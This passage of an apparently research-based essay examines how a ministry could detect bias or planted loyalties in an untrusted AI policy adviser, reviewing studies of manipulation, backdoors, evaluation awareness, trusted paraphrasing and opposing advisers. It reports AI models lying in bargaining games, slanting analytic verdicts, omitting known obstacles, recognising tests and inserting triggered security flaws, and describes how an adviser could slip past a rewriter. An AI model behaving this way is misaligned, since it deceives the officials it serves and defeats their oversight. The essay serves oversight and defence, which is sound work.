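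The office also has to decide which possible beneficiaries to test for. If it checks 20 at the 5% level, it will on average accuse the model of one bias it doesn't have. Keeping the risk of any false accusation at 5% across all 20 raises the number of trials needed for each from 194 to about 370.

### What a changed instruction does to an analysis

Researchers have run tests like this on whole data analyses. Human teams often disagree when they analyse the same data. In the best-known case, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. AI models make it easy to repeat such studies while changing only the analyst's instructions.

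Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with four AI models on three questions, such as whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Some analysts got neutral instructions. Others were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, or were told to look for supporting results. The most extreme instruction encouraged them to try many methods until something worked. Depending on the question, analysts given that instruction supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than those told it was implausible. Just telling analysts that the hypothesis was plausible had a modest effect.

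A separate AI auditor read the full record of each analysis, including the code, and rejected a third of the analyses. It rejected 57% of those produced under the most extreme instruction and 23% of those produced under neutral instructions. Removing the rejected analyses narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it, because many of the slanted analyses contained no clear error. If the minister's office saw only the finished brief, it would find bias harder to detect than this auditor did.

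*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the immigration study with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Giving the agents an anti-immigration opinion changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. When the researchers instead told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its reports that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Its estimates hardly changed, so a tester who compared only those would have found nothing wrong. The agent mostly left out the rule that was supposed to turn estimates into a verdict.

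In Anthropic's experiment with human analysts, the agent influenced the choice of method much more than the final recommendation. A paired test of an adviser therefore has to compare the methods, the estimates and the conclusion.

Two other studies suggest looking first at the adviser's choice of methods. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that AI agents given the same data disagree about as much as human teams do, but that a few choices of method explain most of the disagreement, and sometimes one explains nearly all of it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs and found that each side mostly explored methods that tended to favour its own belief. Thousands of analyses passed review despite supporting opposite conclusions, but the methods used in an analysis were a good predictor of which conclusion it would support. An auditor could list the two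 or three choices of method that matter most in evaluating the retraining pilots, then check whether the adviser's choices change when a different firm stands to benefit.

All of these researchers knew what the bias was, because they had put it in the instructions and could take it out. With an untrusted model, the office has to guess what to vary. If the model favours a supplier of tutoring software that neither bid mentions, swapping Northgate and Calder won't reveal that bias.

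### Why one test says little about another

The office might hope to measure how manipulative a model is in general instead of guessing. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding tested this idea on 13,590 scenarios in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a workshop poster at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They put six models in six settings, including a sale, a debate, a committee and the sorting of an inbox. They also varied the reward for success, how much manipulation would help, and the instructions, which ranged from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission.

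In the bargaining game, two agents each stated how much they valued something and received shares in proportion to their claims, with no penalty for lying. The table shows how often each model lied.

| Model | Manipulation banned | Minimal instructions | Manipulation allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 6% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 47% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 28% | 53% |
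| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 38% | 47% |

Four of the six models lied in more than a quarter of games without anyone suggesting it, and an explicit ban on lying stopped all of them. The ban takes little effort to add and is worth including in any request for advice. But these models had no known hidden aim, and a model with one might ignore the ban.

A model's behaviour in one setting barely predicted its behaviour in another. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how much they manipulated in each of five settings when permitted to. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was negative for four of the ten pairs of settings. Each correlation is very imprecise because it is based on only six models, so the study is better evidence against a strong general tendency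 to manipulate than against a weak one.

The causes of manipulation also differed between settings. In the debate, sales and committee settings, whether models manipulated depended mostly on how much it would help. In the bargaining game, the instructions and the reward mattered more. Telling a model that it would be graded on accuracy had no effect. Passing a sales test therefore doesn't show that a model will write a fair policy brief, and a ministry would need tests built from briefs like its own.

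### A bias that the obvious test would miss

What a test varies also matters when nobody has planted a bias. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* tested AI models during Japan's 2026 snap election by asking them which party each of 36,300 imaginary voters should support. Changing a voter's gender or region moved the recommendations by 0.5 to 7 percentage points, while changing the voter's position on a single policy moved them by 50 to 98 points.

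This looks like good advice, since people should choose a party for its policies. But the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, which holds about 0.9% of lower house seats, to left-leaning voters, although several other parties had similar positions on the issues tested. A test that varied only the voters' demographics would have found fairly little bias.

Free Systems suspects that the cause is which news sources the models can read. The Communist Party runs a free online newspaper that covers politics daily, while the major national papers have tried to block AI companies from collecting their articles. The party's website was among the sources the models cited most. When the researchers asked models to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, they recognised every major newspaper and television network but often classed the party's site as independent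 journalism.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could ask the same questions with the party's site removed, or with the newspapers restored, and see whether the model recommends a wider range of parties. The concentration on one party is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If the Communist Party fits a voter's views slightly better than its rivals do, a model that always names the best match will name it every time.

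If Free Systems is right, a ministry could find the same problem in the advice it receives. A model that can read a training company's free reports but not the academic journals that criticise them would favour the company, even without any loyalty to it. The ministry could check for this by giving the model different sets of documents and comparing its recommendations.

### Rare questions and models that recognise tests

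Most testing averages over many routine questions, but a model with a hidden aim might act on it only when the stakes are high. Suppose a model picks each firm equally often in 999 decisions out of 1,000 and always picks Northgate in the other one. Overall it picks Northgate 50.05% of the time, and distinguishing that from an even split would take nearly 8 million trials. If the office happened to test the one decision where the model is biased, six runs would be enough, because an unbiased model would pick the same firm six times in a row only 3% of the time.

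Running a few trials on each of the decisions a dishonest adviser would care about most is therefore better than running thousands on ordinary ones. For the retraining minister, those decisions are the largest contracts, the rules on who may bid, and any choice that would be hard to reverse. The list will be incomplete because the office doesn't know the model's goals.

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's November 2026 safety report on the two models, which states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Both new models were also more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work, the kind of omission that worries the minister. OpenAI warned in a September addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed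 failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

A government office can make its tests hard to recognise by sending each real request twice, once in its original form and once with the names swapped. The model then has few clues about which version the office will use. This works less well with real firms, because the model may know enough about them to notice that the bid under Calder's name describes Northgate's history.

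### When there is no neutral answer

Swapping the names on two bids works as a test for bias even when the tester doesn't know which bid is better, because the right choice shouldn't depend on which name is on which bid. "Extend the programme" and "run longer trials" differ in substance, so they can't be swapped in the same way. If a model recommends extension in 70% of runs, it may be biased, or extension may be the better option.

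The office could instead reverse the evidence, giving the model one set of evaluations in which six pilots succeeded and four failed, and another in which four succeeded and six failed. A model that recommends extension both times appears to lean toward it. But that lean can be justified, for example by the cost of closing courses and reopening them later. The test would show that the model requires less evidence for one option than for the other, but the minister would still have to decide whether it should.

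Srivastav and colleagues see this as a general obstacle to detecting manipulation. Whether advice is helpful persuasion, suitable personalisation or covert steering depends on the user and the situation, and there is no agreed description of manipulation-free advice. Comparing several models can reveal one that differs from the rest, but it wouldn't have helped in Japan, where all the models leaned the same way.

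Some countries have an outside standard for advice on which party to vote for. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which more than 21 million people used in 2021, matches voters to parties by comparing their answers with the parties' published positions on the same questions. Researchers could compare a model's recommendations with the Wahl-O-Mat's. No such standard exists for advice on whether to extend a retraining programme.

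### Judging the advice directly

If comparing answers isn't enough, the office could ask another AI model to judge whether each brief is manipulative. Srivastav and colleagues tested this on thousands of answers, half of which they had made manipulative. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 which tactic to look for, it caught 88% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

A judge with those error rates is much less useful when manipulation is rare. If 10 of every 1,000 briefs are manipulative, it would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag 99 of the other 990, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct. If a share π of briefs is manipulative, and the judge catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then the proportion of correct warnings is *c*π ÷ [*c*π + *f*(1 − π)]. When manipulation is rare, reducing *f* raises this proportion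 far more than increasing *c* does.

A real auditor wouldn't know which tactic to look for. Without being told the tactic, GPT-4.1 missed 20% of the manipulative answers. The newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms but missed 27%. The manipulation in this test was also fairly obvious and contained in single answers, so a brief that misleads through careful choices about what to include and omit should be harder to catch.

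Judging whether advice is good is even harder. *TASTE* measures this difficulty for proposals in AI safety research. As with policy options, nobody can quickly find out which proposal would have worked best. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. At first, when choosing between two proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% when they discussed their disagreements in pairs and kept only the judgements they felt strongly about.

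Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs with a clear gap in scores. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

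The benchmark is too small to rank the models with confidence. By the earlier calculation, distinguishing a 60% success rate from chance takes about 194 comparisons. The benchmark has 92, so a model with a true success rate of 60% would pass the test only about half the time. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions warned against this. A model that judges policy briefs this way might approve one that answers the minister's question neatly but never points out that it was the wrong question.

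### Loyalties planted in government models

A planted loyalty combines most of these difficulties, because whoever planted it can choose when it appears. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, examines the problem in the United States, where the government signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2025. Officials use these models for research, memos and summaries of bills. Drawing on a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the paper distinguishes a general ideological slant from two narrower threats: a backdoor, which makes a model act covertly when a particular trigger appears, and a secret loyalty, which leads a model to advance someone's interests whenever there is an opportunity.

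Paired tests are well suited to detecting a general slant, since it should show up on many questions. A backdoor is much harder to find. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Someone who tested the models only with 2023 would have seen nothing unusual. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour also failed. A secret loyalty has no fixed trigger, but the tester still has to guess whose interests the model favours.

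Access to more than the model's answers can help auditors. In another experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask it questions failed. An auditor might notice that the training data often describes a particular firm or politician favourably, and could then concentrate paired tests on that name. But the foundation notes that a surprisingly small number of documents can plant a trigger, so the data may contain little for an auditor to find.

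Auditors can also look for a bias in a model's internal activity. One tool for this is an activation oracle, a second model trained to answer questions about that activity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a test by Fornasiere and colleagues in which an oracle built from a model with a planted quirk failed to detect that quirk, while an oracle built from a clean model found it. An auditor who suspects that a model acquired a loyalty during training would therefore want to build the oracle from a copy saved before that happened. Fornasiere and colleagues leave open whether an oracle built from an early copy still works on a later version.

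Most outside auditors have none of this access. In the United States, the bodies best placed to get it belong to the executive branch, which has good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state but much less reason to look for loyalty to itself. The executive branch also buys the companies' products and controls their export licences, so a company might shape a model to please the government without being asked. The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. It suggests that, until then, independent researchers test the commercial models that congressional offices already use. Unless the companies give them more access, those researchers will work under the same limits as the team that failed to find the hidden goal.

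## Does having a trusted model rewrite the advice help?

If the minister's office can't find out which way an adviser leans, it can still try to weaken the adviser's influence. One proposal is trusted paraphrasing, in which a trusted model restates the advice. The office sends its question and the ten evaluations to the untrusted model, which writes a memo. The office then instructs the trusted model to restate the memo in plain language or under fixed headings while keeping its content. The minister reads only the restatement. Answers to follow-up questions must also be paraphrased, or the minister will see the untrusted model's own wording.

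Having a trusted model rewrite advice is an idea from AI control research, where a trusted model often checks or edits an untrusted model's work before anyone uses it. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) propose such rewriting for AI companies whose staff work with a model that may be trying to escape their control. They expect it to work best against messages that exploit emotions, social pressure or cognitive biases, because these depend on presentation. They think it is probably "very ineffective" against reasoned argument and deception, including deception by omission, because these work through a message's meaning.

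These are predictions, and Dassanayake and colleagues noted that nobody had yet shown that the method works. Since then, no published experiment seems to have tested the whole arrangement of a biased adviser, a trusted rewriter and a person who sees only the rewrite. Researchers have tested several of its parts.

### A memo before and after

Suppose the untrusted model favours a national programme and writes this:

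> Minister, your faith in retraining was right, and six districts have now proved it. A year after the course, participants there were 8 percentage points more likely to be in work than similar people who did not take it. Behind that number are parents who can pay the rent again. We can finish what you began and take the programme nationwide, or we can close it and tell those families we gave up. Every month we hesitate, thousands more people miss out.

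A trusted model might restate it like this:

> The recommendation is to extend the programme nationwide. In six districts, participants were on average 8 percentage points more likely to be in work after a year than similar people who did not take the course. The options are to extend the programme or close it. If the decision is delayed, thousands of people a month would go without the course.

The trusted model's restatement removes the praise, the mention of parents and the talk of giving up. But it still leaves out the four pilots that found no gain, and the 8-point gain it reports comes from the six small pilots alone. A minister who takes those six as a fair sample will be just as overconfident after reading either version. The options still don't include regional extension or longer trials. The trusted model made no mistake, because its job was to restate what the memo contained.

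The restatement does make it easier to see the fault in offering only two options, finishing and giving up. The original makes that choice sound like a moral test, but when the options are simply listed, a minister might well ask whether there are others.

| Way of steering | What a faithful restatement does to it |
|---|---|
| Emotional wording, flattery | Removes it |
| Putting points in a persuasive order | Removes it if the form fixes the order |
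| Describing results only as gains or only as losses | Removes it if the rewriter gives both |
| Sounding surer of some studies than others | Can even out the verbs, but the rewriter needs the studies to know whether they deserve equal confidence |
| Criticising only unfavourable studies | Leaves it |
| Selecting the evidence | Leaves it |
| Limiting the options | Leaves it |
| Choosing the method or measure | Leaves it |

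### How much of the influence is in the wording?

The evidence suggests that wording doesn't do most of the persuading, which limits how much rewriting can help. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined conversations in which an AI model talks people out of conspiracy theories. In a neutral version, where the model wasn't told to persuade but could still offer relevant facts and counterarguments, belief in the theory fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the ordinary persuasive version. Only a model told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did clearly worse. The data don't rule out a difference of four or five points between the neutral and persuasive versions, so tone may matter a little.

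This fits the political experiments, where *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* links each additional factual claim to about 0.3 points more persuasion. It also fits the DeepMind policy studies, in which a model told to use manipulative techniques did no better than one told not to deceive. In all of these experiments, most of the effect seems to have come from facts and arguments that a paraphrase would keep, though none of them tested rewriting a finished text.

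Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, come closer to a before-and-after comparison. They had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation of it in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The style did not meaningfully change how often people were right. Explanations made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. In an exploratory analysis, the more persuasive explanations seemed to make it harder to tell good predictions from bad ones. This is the best evidence here for stripping out the rhetoric, but it is weak and concerns small decisions made in seconds.

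### When neutral wording makes a slant more believable

Overheated language can make a reader more careful, and rewriting removes that cue. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had a model tone down opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American broadcaster, and showed them to conservatives. In the first experiment, with 176 Republicans, the model could only swap charged words for milder ones. This had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed.

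In the second experiment, the model could restructure whole sentences but was told not to add any facts. Conservatives now found the headlines more trustworthy, were more willing to consider the argument, and were more inclined to agree that a headline told the whole story. If the same thing happened with the retraining memo, the minister would be more likely to think it complete after the rewrite, even though the same four evaluations would still be missing.

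The comparison with trusted paraphrasing is imperfect because headlines are much shorter than memos, and the model in the second experiment was told to suit a conservative style as well as to make the language less emotional. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants partisans to read each other's newspapers, but less welcome when the writer may have a hidden aim and the reader was right to be suspicious.

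Feroz and Kunst also had six AI models play the human readers. All six predicted that swapping words would work, but it had no effect on the real readers. An office that asks a model whether a rewrite has removed the slant may therefore get an overly optimistic answer.

A summary can influence people's views even when it adds no information. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested summaries built only from headlines and snippets that participants could already see on a mock results page, and the summaries still affected their views. In *First Impressions*, an experiment with 278 people, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews shaped opinions and that people often underestimated this effect. A trusted model's restatement could have a similar influence, no matter who chose the facts in it.

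### What the rewriter gets wrong

A trusted model can change the meaning of the advice it rewrites, even though it isn't working against the minister. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three small commercial models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. A model asked only to correct the grammar reversed the argument by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and it deleted "perhaps". The models changed the meaning of the essays far more than the students did when revising their own work.

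Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured how readers perceive such changes. Almost 3,000 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion, and AI models wrote their own versions from a rating, bullet points or the full paragraph. In the main study, readers who did not know which was which judged the AI versions more extreme by 4.5 points out of 100 and more confident by 7.8. The distortion was smallest, but still present, when a model was given the full paragraph and simply told to rewrite it. All three models tested distorted the opinions in much the same direction, so switching to another company's model would not have solved the problem.

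In a follow-up with nearly 8,000 readers, AI versions that distorted the original only slightly were no more persuasive than the human text, while heavily distorted ones moved readers 2.9 points further. So a careless rewriter meant to tone down a memo could remove the flattery but make the recommendation more persuasive.

Telling the model to preserve the writer's position had no statistically significant effect. Generating several versions and using a separately trained model to pick the one closest to the writer's own stance cut the added extremity by 55%. The writers liked those versions less, but an office can accept that because a memo doesn't need to be enjoyable.

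The risk grows if the trusted model also shortens the advice. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* that LLM summaries of news interviews and product reviews changed the tone of the original in about 22% of cases, for example from neutral to negative. About 6% gave noticeably more weight to the start of the text. One of the more effective remedies was to split the document into three parts, summarise each separately and give each a third of the space. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared one-sentence news summaries by 27 systems with those by human writers. Several large models put an interpretation on the story more often than the humans did, particularly in politics. One described a study about donkey and water buffalo meat in South African burgers as "a growing scandal".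 The models in both studies are old, and today's make fewer crude mistakes, but any summariser still has to choose what to leave out.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), which examines AI summaries of European Parliament debates, distinguishes leaving a speaker out from misreporting what the speaker said. Either error could harm a minister who relies on summarised advice. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that on two questions put to the public, every model tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. So if the untrusted model honestly mentioned one dissenting evaluation among nine favourable ones, the trusted model's summary might omit it. Having the trusted model restate every claim is safer than having it summarise, but saves the minister no time.

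### Advice the rewriter does not understand

Where the untrusted model's advice is most valuable, the weaker trusted model may be least able to restate it.

Suppose the memo warns that one pilot matched participants with non-participants who had earned the same in the previous month. People often join a course just after losing work, so their earnings are temporarily low and would partly recover without the course. The non-participants may have low earnings permanently. Matching the two groups on one bad month makes the course look better than it is. A trusted model that doesn't follow this argument might write that the pilot "compared people with similar earnings", which would reassure readers about the pilot instead of warning them.

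The office could tell the trusted model to copy any passage it can't confidently restate and mark it for a human specialist. This would keep the warning, but a dishonest adviser could then avoid the rewriting by putting its most persuasive material in technical language that the trusted model will copy. Nobody seems to have measured how often this rule would preserve warnings or how often advisers would exploit it. Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment by giving specialists the original and the restated memo and comparing which errors of method they catch in each.

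### Stronger versions

Most of the proposed improvements try to reveal what the memo leaves out, which requires the trusted model to add content of its own rather than just paraphrase.

| Version | Is it still paraphrase? | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Plain restatement | Yes | Neutral rewriting and AI summaries separately, but not the whole arrangement |
| Fixed headings | Yes, if the model writes "none given" under an empty heading | Whether marking gaps helps models notice missing text |
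| List of options not discussed | No, the model supplies the options | Whether models can find missing items in other kinds of list |
| Check against the office's own documents | No, it is an audit | The same kind of check on medical notes |
| Independent search for omitted evidence | No, it is new research | Nothing close to policy advice |

Fixed headings are the easiest of these to adopt. The office might require sections for the evidence for and against the recommendation, the options considered, and what would change the recommendation. In the restated memo, "Evidence against: none given" would be hard to miss. *AbsenceBench* (2025) provides indirect support. It tests whether language models can spot text removed from a document. They did badly, but improved substantially when the researchers put placeholders where the missing text had been. A heading with nothing under it is a similar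 placeholder, though the experiment did not test human readers such as ministers.

A short form also leaves room for fewer arguments, which could make the adviser less persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI lost its advantage over elite debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. But an adviser that knows the headings can prepare for them, for example by putting one weak, unfavourable pilot under "evidence against". As the earlier odds table showed, one such admission does little to weaken its case.

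Asking the trusted model to list options that the memo doesn't discuss goes further, but the model may miss important ones. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, such as synonyms, with two correct entries missing, and found the missing entries only 10–15% of the time. More capable models suggested more additions but were no better at finding the missing entries. A minister might therefore receive five extra options and still not see the important one. Missing policy options are probably easier to find than missing synonyms, because extending a programme to some regions first, for example, is a standard idea that most models would suggest.

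Checking the memo against the office's own documents looks more promising. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI checkers on notes of medical consultations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the checkers scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling sound notes from notes with an added or altered fact. When the researchers removed a fact, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.63. Rewording the instructions did not produce a usable detector of missing facts.

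The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, so both still missed most of the notes with omissions. The minister's case should be easier, since a model only needs a list of the ten evaluations to check which ones the memo reports. This would expose the six-pilot memo, but not a memo that mentions all ten and criticises only the unfavourable ones, or one that uses a flattering average.

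Dassanayake and colleagues point out that a checker can catch an omission only if it has the same information as the adviser, and that a weaker checker may miss implications that the adviser noticed. If the untrusted adviser found its own sources, the trusted checker has to search for sources too.

The trusted model's search will have its own blind spots. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with those the public sent in. Sixty percent of the AI's claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of the public's, and fewer than 1% of the AI's claims drew on experience. A model searching for what the retraining memo left out might raise a point about tendering rules and never mention that trainees in rural districts couldn't get to the classes. It would also choose which evidence to report and how much, which makes it a second adviser even if nobody has asked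 it to argue against the original advice.

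## Do opposing AI advisers protect the decision-maker?

A trusted model that searches for what the memo left out is almost a rival adviser. The minister's office could go further and ask a second model to argue against the programme, so that this model would have a reason to mention the four pilots that found no gain. Governments tried this with human advisers long before AI, with mixed results.

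### Arguing in front of the president

*The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972) examines American decisions to enter or escalate foreign conflicts. Alexander George, a political scientist, thought a president should organise disagreement among officials instead of discouraging it, and he called this multiple advocacy. The president has three jobs under this system. The first is to make sure that somebody speaks for each option worth considering. The second is to even out the advocates' resources, which for George included expertise, access to the president and allies in Congress. The third is to catch failures in the process before they affect the choice, and George lists nine types of failure.

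George wanted the national security adviser to run this system and do little else. An official who also recommends policies, defends them in public or carries them out has a stake in which side wins. Moens, who studied decisions under President Carter, concluded that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, turned from a broker into an advocate. With AI advisers, whoever picks the models, writes their instructions and passes their arguments to the minister can likewise favor one side without joining the debate, so the office shouldn't leave that work to either adviser.

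Appointing an adviser to disagree does not protect a decision-maker who ignores the objections. In the notes to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George cites an account of how Lyndon Johnson's White House "domesticated" its devil's advocates over Vietnam, coming to expect their objections without acting on them. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey reportedly objected in earnest to bombing North Vietnam, and the White House shut him out of its inner councils for months. An AI opponent has no career to lose, so it can keep objecting firmly. But a minister who knows that the model has been told to object to everything may stop listening, as Johnson did.

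The usual evidence for multiple advocacy is a pair of decisions about Vietnam. *Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) summarises research comparing Dwight Eisenhower's choice not to send ground troops in 1954 with Lyndon Johnson's choice to escalate in 1965. Eisenhower brought together officials with different views and listened to them debate, while Johnson discouraged dissent. *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler* (George, 1972) also cites the Cuban missile crisis as a case where multiple advocacy helped. These are a few famous decisions, and presidents who invite argument may be more careful in other ways. George admitted that his evidence came from a narrow class of decisions, and that none of the participants in the vigorous 1954 debate had adequate analysis to support what they said.

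An opposing adviser can also fail to change the decision, even from a senior position. Colin Powell, George W. Bush's secretary of state, had serious reservations about invading Iraq, but Bush invaded anyway.

Destler (1972), in *Multiple Advocacy*, objected that George had described the manager's role carefully but paid little attention to where the manager would get the power to perform it. Destler also quoted Theodore Sorensen, a former White House aide, who pointed out that a president choosing between pieces of advice is also choosing between advisers, and will be slow to overrule a cabinet member whose pride is at stake. AI advisers remove this problem, since the minister can reject a model's advice without offending a colleague. But they don't address Mitchell's objection that prescribing multiple advocacy assumes presidents can adapt to a system that may not suit the way they think.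 Research that Pfiffner reviews suggests that some presidents work best with conflicting opinions, while others are more comfortable with a small group that agrees.

### An opponent for the ten pilots

In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied when opposing advisers help a decision-maker, assuming that advisers can withhold facts but can't invent them. A single adviser can mislead a decision-maker who takes every report at face value. Two advisers with opposite interests can't do so as easily, because each wants to report the facts that the other wants to hide. The decision-maker doesn't need to understand the advisers' strategies or suspect either of them.

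In the retraining case, six evaluations favour the programme and four don't. Each favourable one doubles the odds that the programme works, and each unfavourable one halves them. The supporter reports only the six, and an equally one-sided opponent reports only the four. The minister, who has read none of the evaluations, combines what the two advisers say.

| Who advises | What the minister hears | Estimate that extension is right |
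|---|---|---|
| One supporter | 6 favourable | 98% |
| Two supporters | The same 6 favourable, twice | 98%, or over 99.9% if the minister counts them as 12 |
| A supporter and an opponent | 6 favourable, 4 unfavourable | 80% |
| A supporter, and an opponent who finds only half the unfavourable results | 6 favourable, 2 unfavourable | 94% |
| A supporter who finds only half the favourable results, and an opponent who finds everything | 3 favourable, 4 unfavourable | 33% |

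With a capable supporter and a capable opponent, the minister reaches 80%, the same as after reading all ten. A second supporter adds nothing, and does harm if the minister mistakes agreement for new evidence. In 2001 Vijay Krishna and John Morgan reached a similar conclusion about advice that nobody can check. When two experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both adds little to consulting the less biased one alone, because neither has a reason to correct the other's exaggeration.

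The last two rows show why George cared about resources. If one adviser is better at searching, the minister's conclusion depends partly on which side got the better model. An office that pits a strong untrusted model against a weaker trusted one should expect this problem, and could reduce it by giving both models the complete set of evaluations so that neither has to search for them.

An opposing adviser can also fail to raise an option that the first one left out. Suppose one model argues for a national programme and the other for closing it. Mentioning regional extension or longer trials would help neither case, so after a vigorous argument the minister may conclude that the only choices are a national programme or closure. George therefore wanted an advocate for every option worth considering, but somebody has to list those options first.

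Two good critics can also leave the minister with too little confidence, which would suit an adviser who wanted no action taken. In an earlier example, an adviser's accurate criticisms meant that an evaluation changed the odds by a factor of only 1.2 instead of 2. If both advisers do this to each other's evidence, all ten evaluations lose most of their weight, and the minister ends up 59% confident instead of 80%.

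### When the advisers shape the evidence

Opponents can help the decision-maker even more if they can commission studies. In 2017, Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica extended their model, in which one adviser chooses the test, to include several competing advisers. In the earlier example, the supporter's study led the minister to adopt 60 of 100 programmes, although only 30 worked.

An opponent could now run a second study on those 60 that identifies one working programme with certainty but does not distinguish among the rest. Of the remaining 59, only 29 work, which is 49% and just below the minister's 50% threshold, so the minister rejects them all. Adoptions fall from 60 to 1. The supporter then has a reason to add a sharper study, and neither side is content to stop until the studies have separated the 30 programmes that work from the 70 that don't. The minister is then right about all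 100, compared with 70 when the supporter worked alone.

This result holds only if each adviser can add any study it likes to what the other has provided. If the ministry gives the pilots' raw data to only one model, the other can't respond in this way. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) summarises the general finding that the effect of competition depends on the information environment.

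Advisers may also be able to lie, but at some risk to themselves. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models two sources with opposite biases. Both know the truth, and each faces a larger penalty the further its report departs from it. When the facts clearly favour one action, both report truthfully. When the decision is close, each sometimes misreports, so the decision-maker gets the least reliable information when the choice is hardest.

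In Sanesi and Vaccari's model, adding an opposing source helps the reader if that source has enough to lose by lying. Otherwise, it adds distortions of its own. A sufficiently sceptical reader, who can already get nearly the whole truth from one source, may do better without a second. They conclude that having several sources and holding them accountable work best together. Fact-checking therefore has a further use, because it gives sources more to lose by making false claims, and an opponent who can't safely lie has to rely on facts the other source left out.

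### When a second adviser makes the first less honest

More advice can leave a leader with less information if nobody can check what the advisers say. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who chooses a number between 0 and 1. The leader and the advisers each have one rough clue about the best number, and each adviser wants a somewhat higher or lower number than the leader does.

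In the version where all the clues are equally good, an adviser who wants the number to be 0.11 higher than is best for the leader tells the truth if it is the only adviser. Changing its report from "low" to "high" would raise the leader's choice by 0.25, leaving it 0.14 above the adviser's target, whereas the truth leaves it only 0.11 below. When a second adviser also reports truthfully, the leader has more information, and each report moves the choice by only 0.20. The first adviser now does better by lying, because a lie misses its target by 0.09 and the truth misses by 0.11.

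An adviser in this setting is honest only if its bias is no more than half the amount by which its report moves the decision. The limit on bias is 0.125 for a single adviser and 0.10 for each of two. Migrow and colleagues find that a leader may therefore do best to drop a loyal but poorly informed adviser to keep a better-informed one honest. If the better-informed adviser's bias grows further, the leader should switch back to the loyal one.

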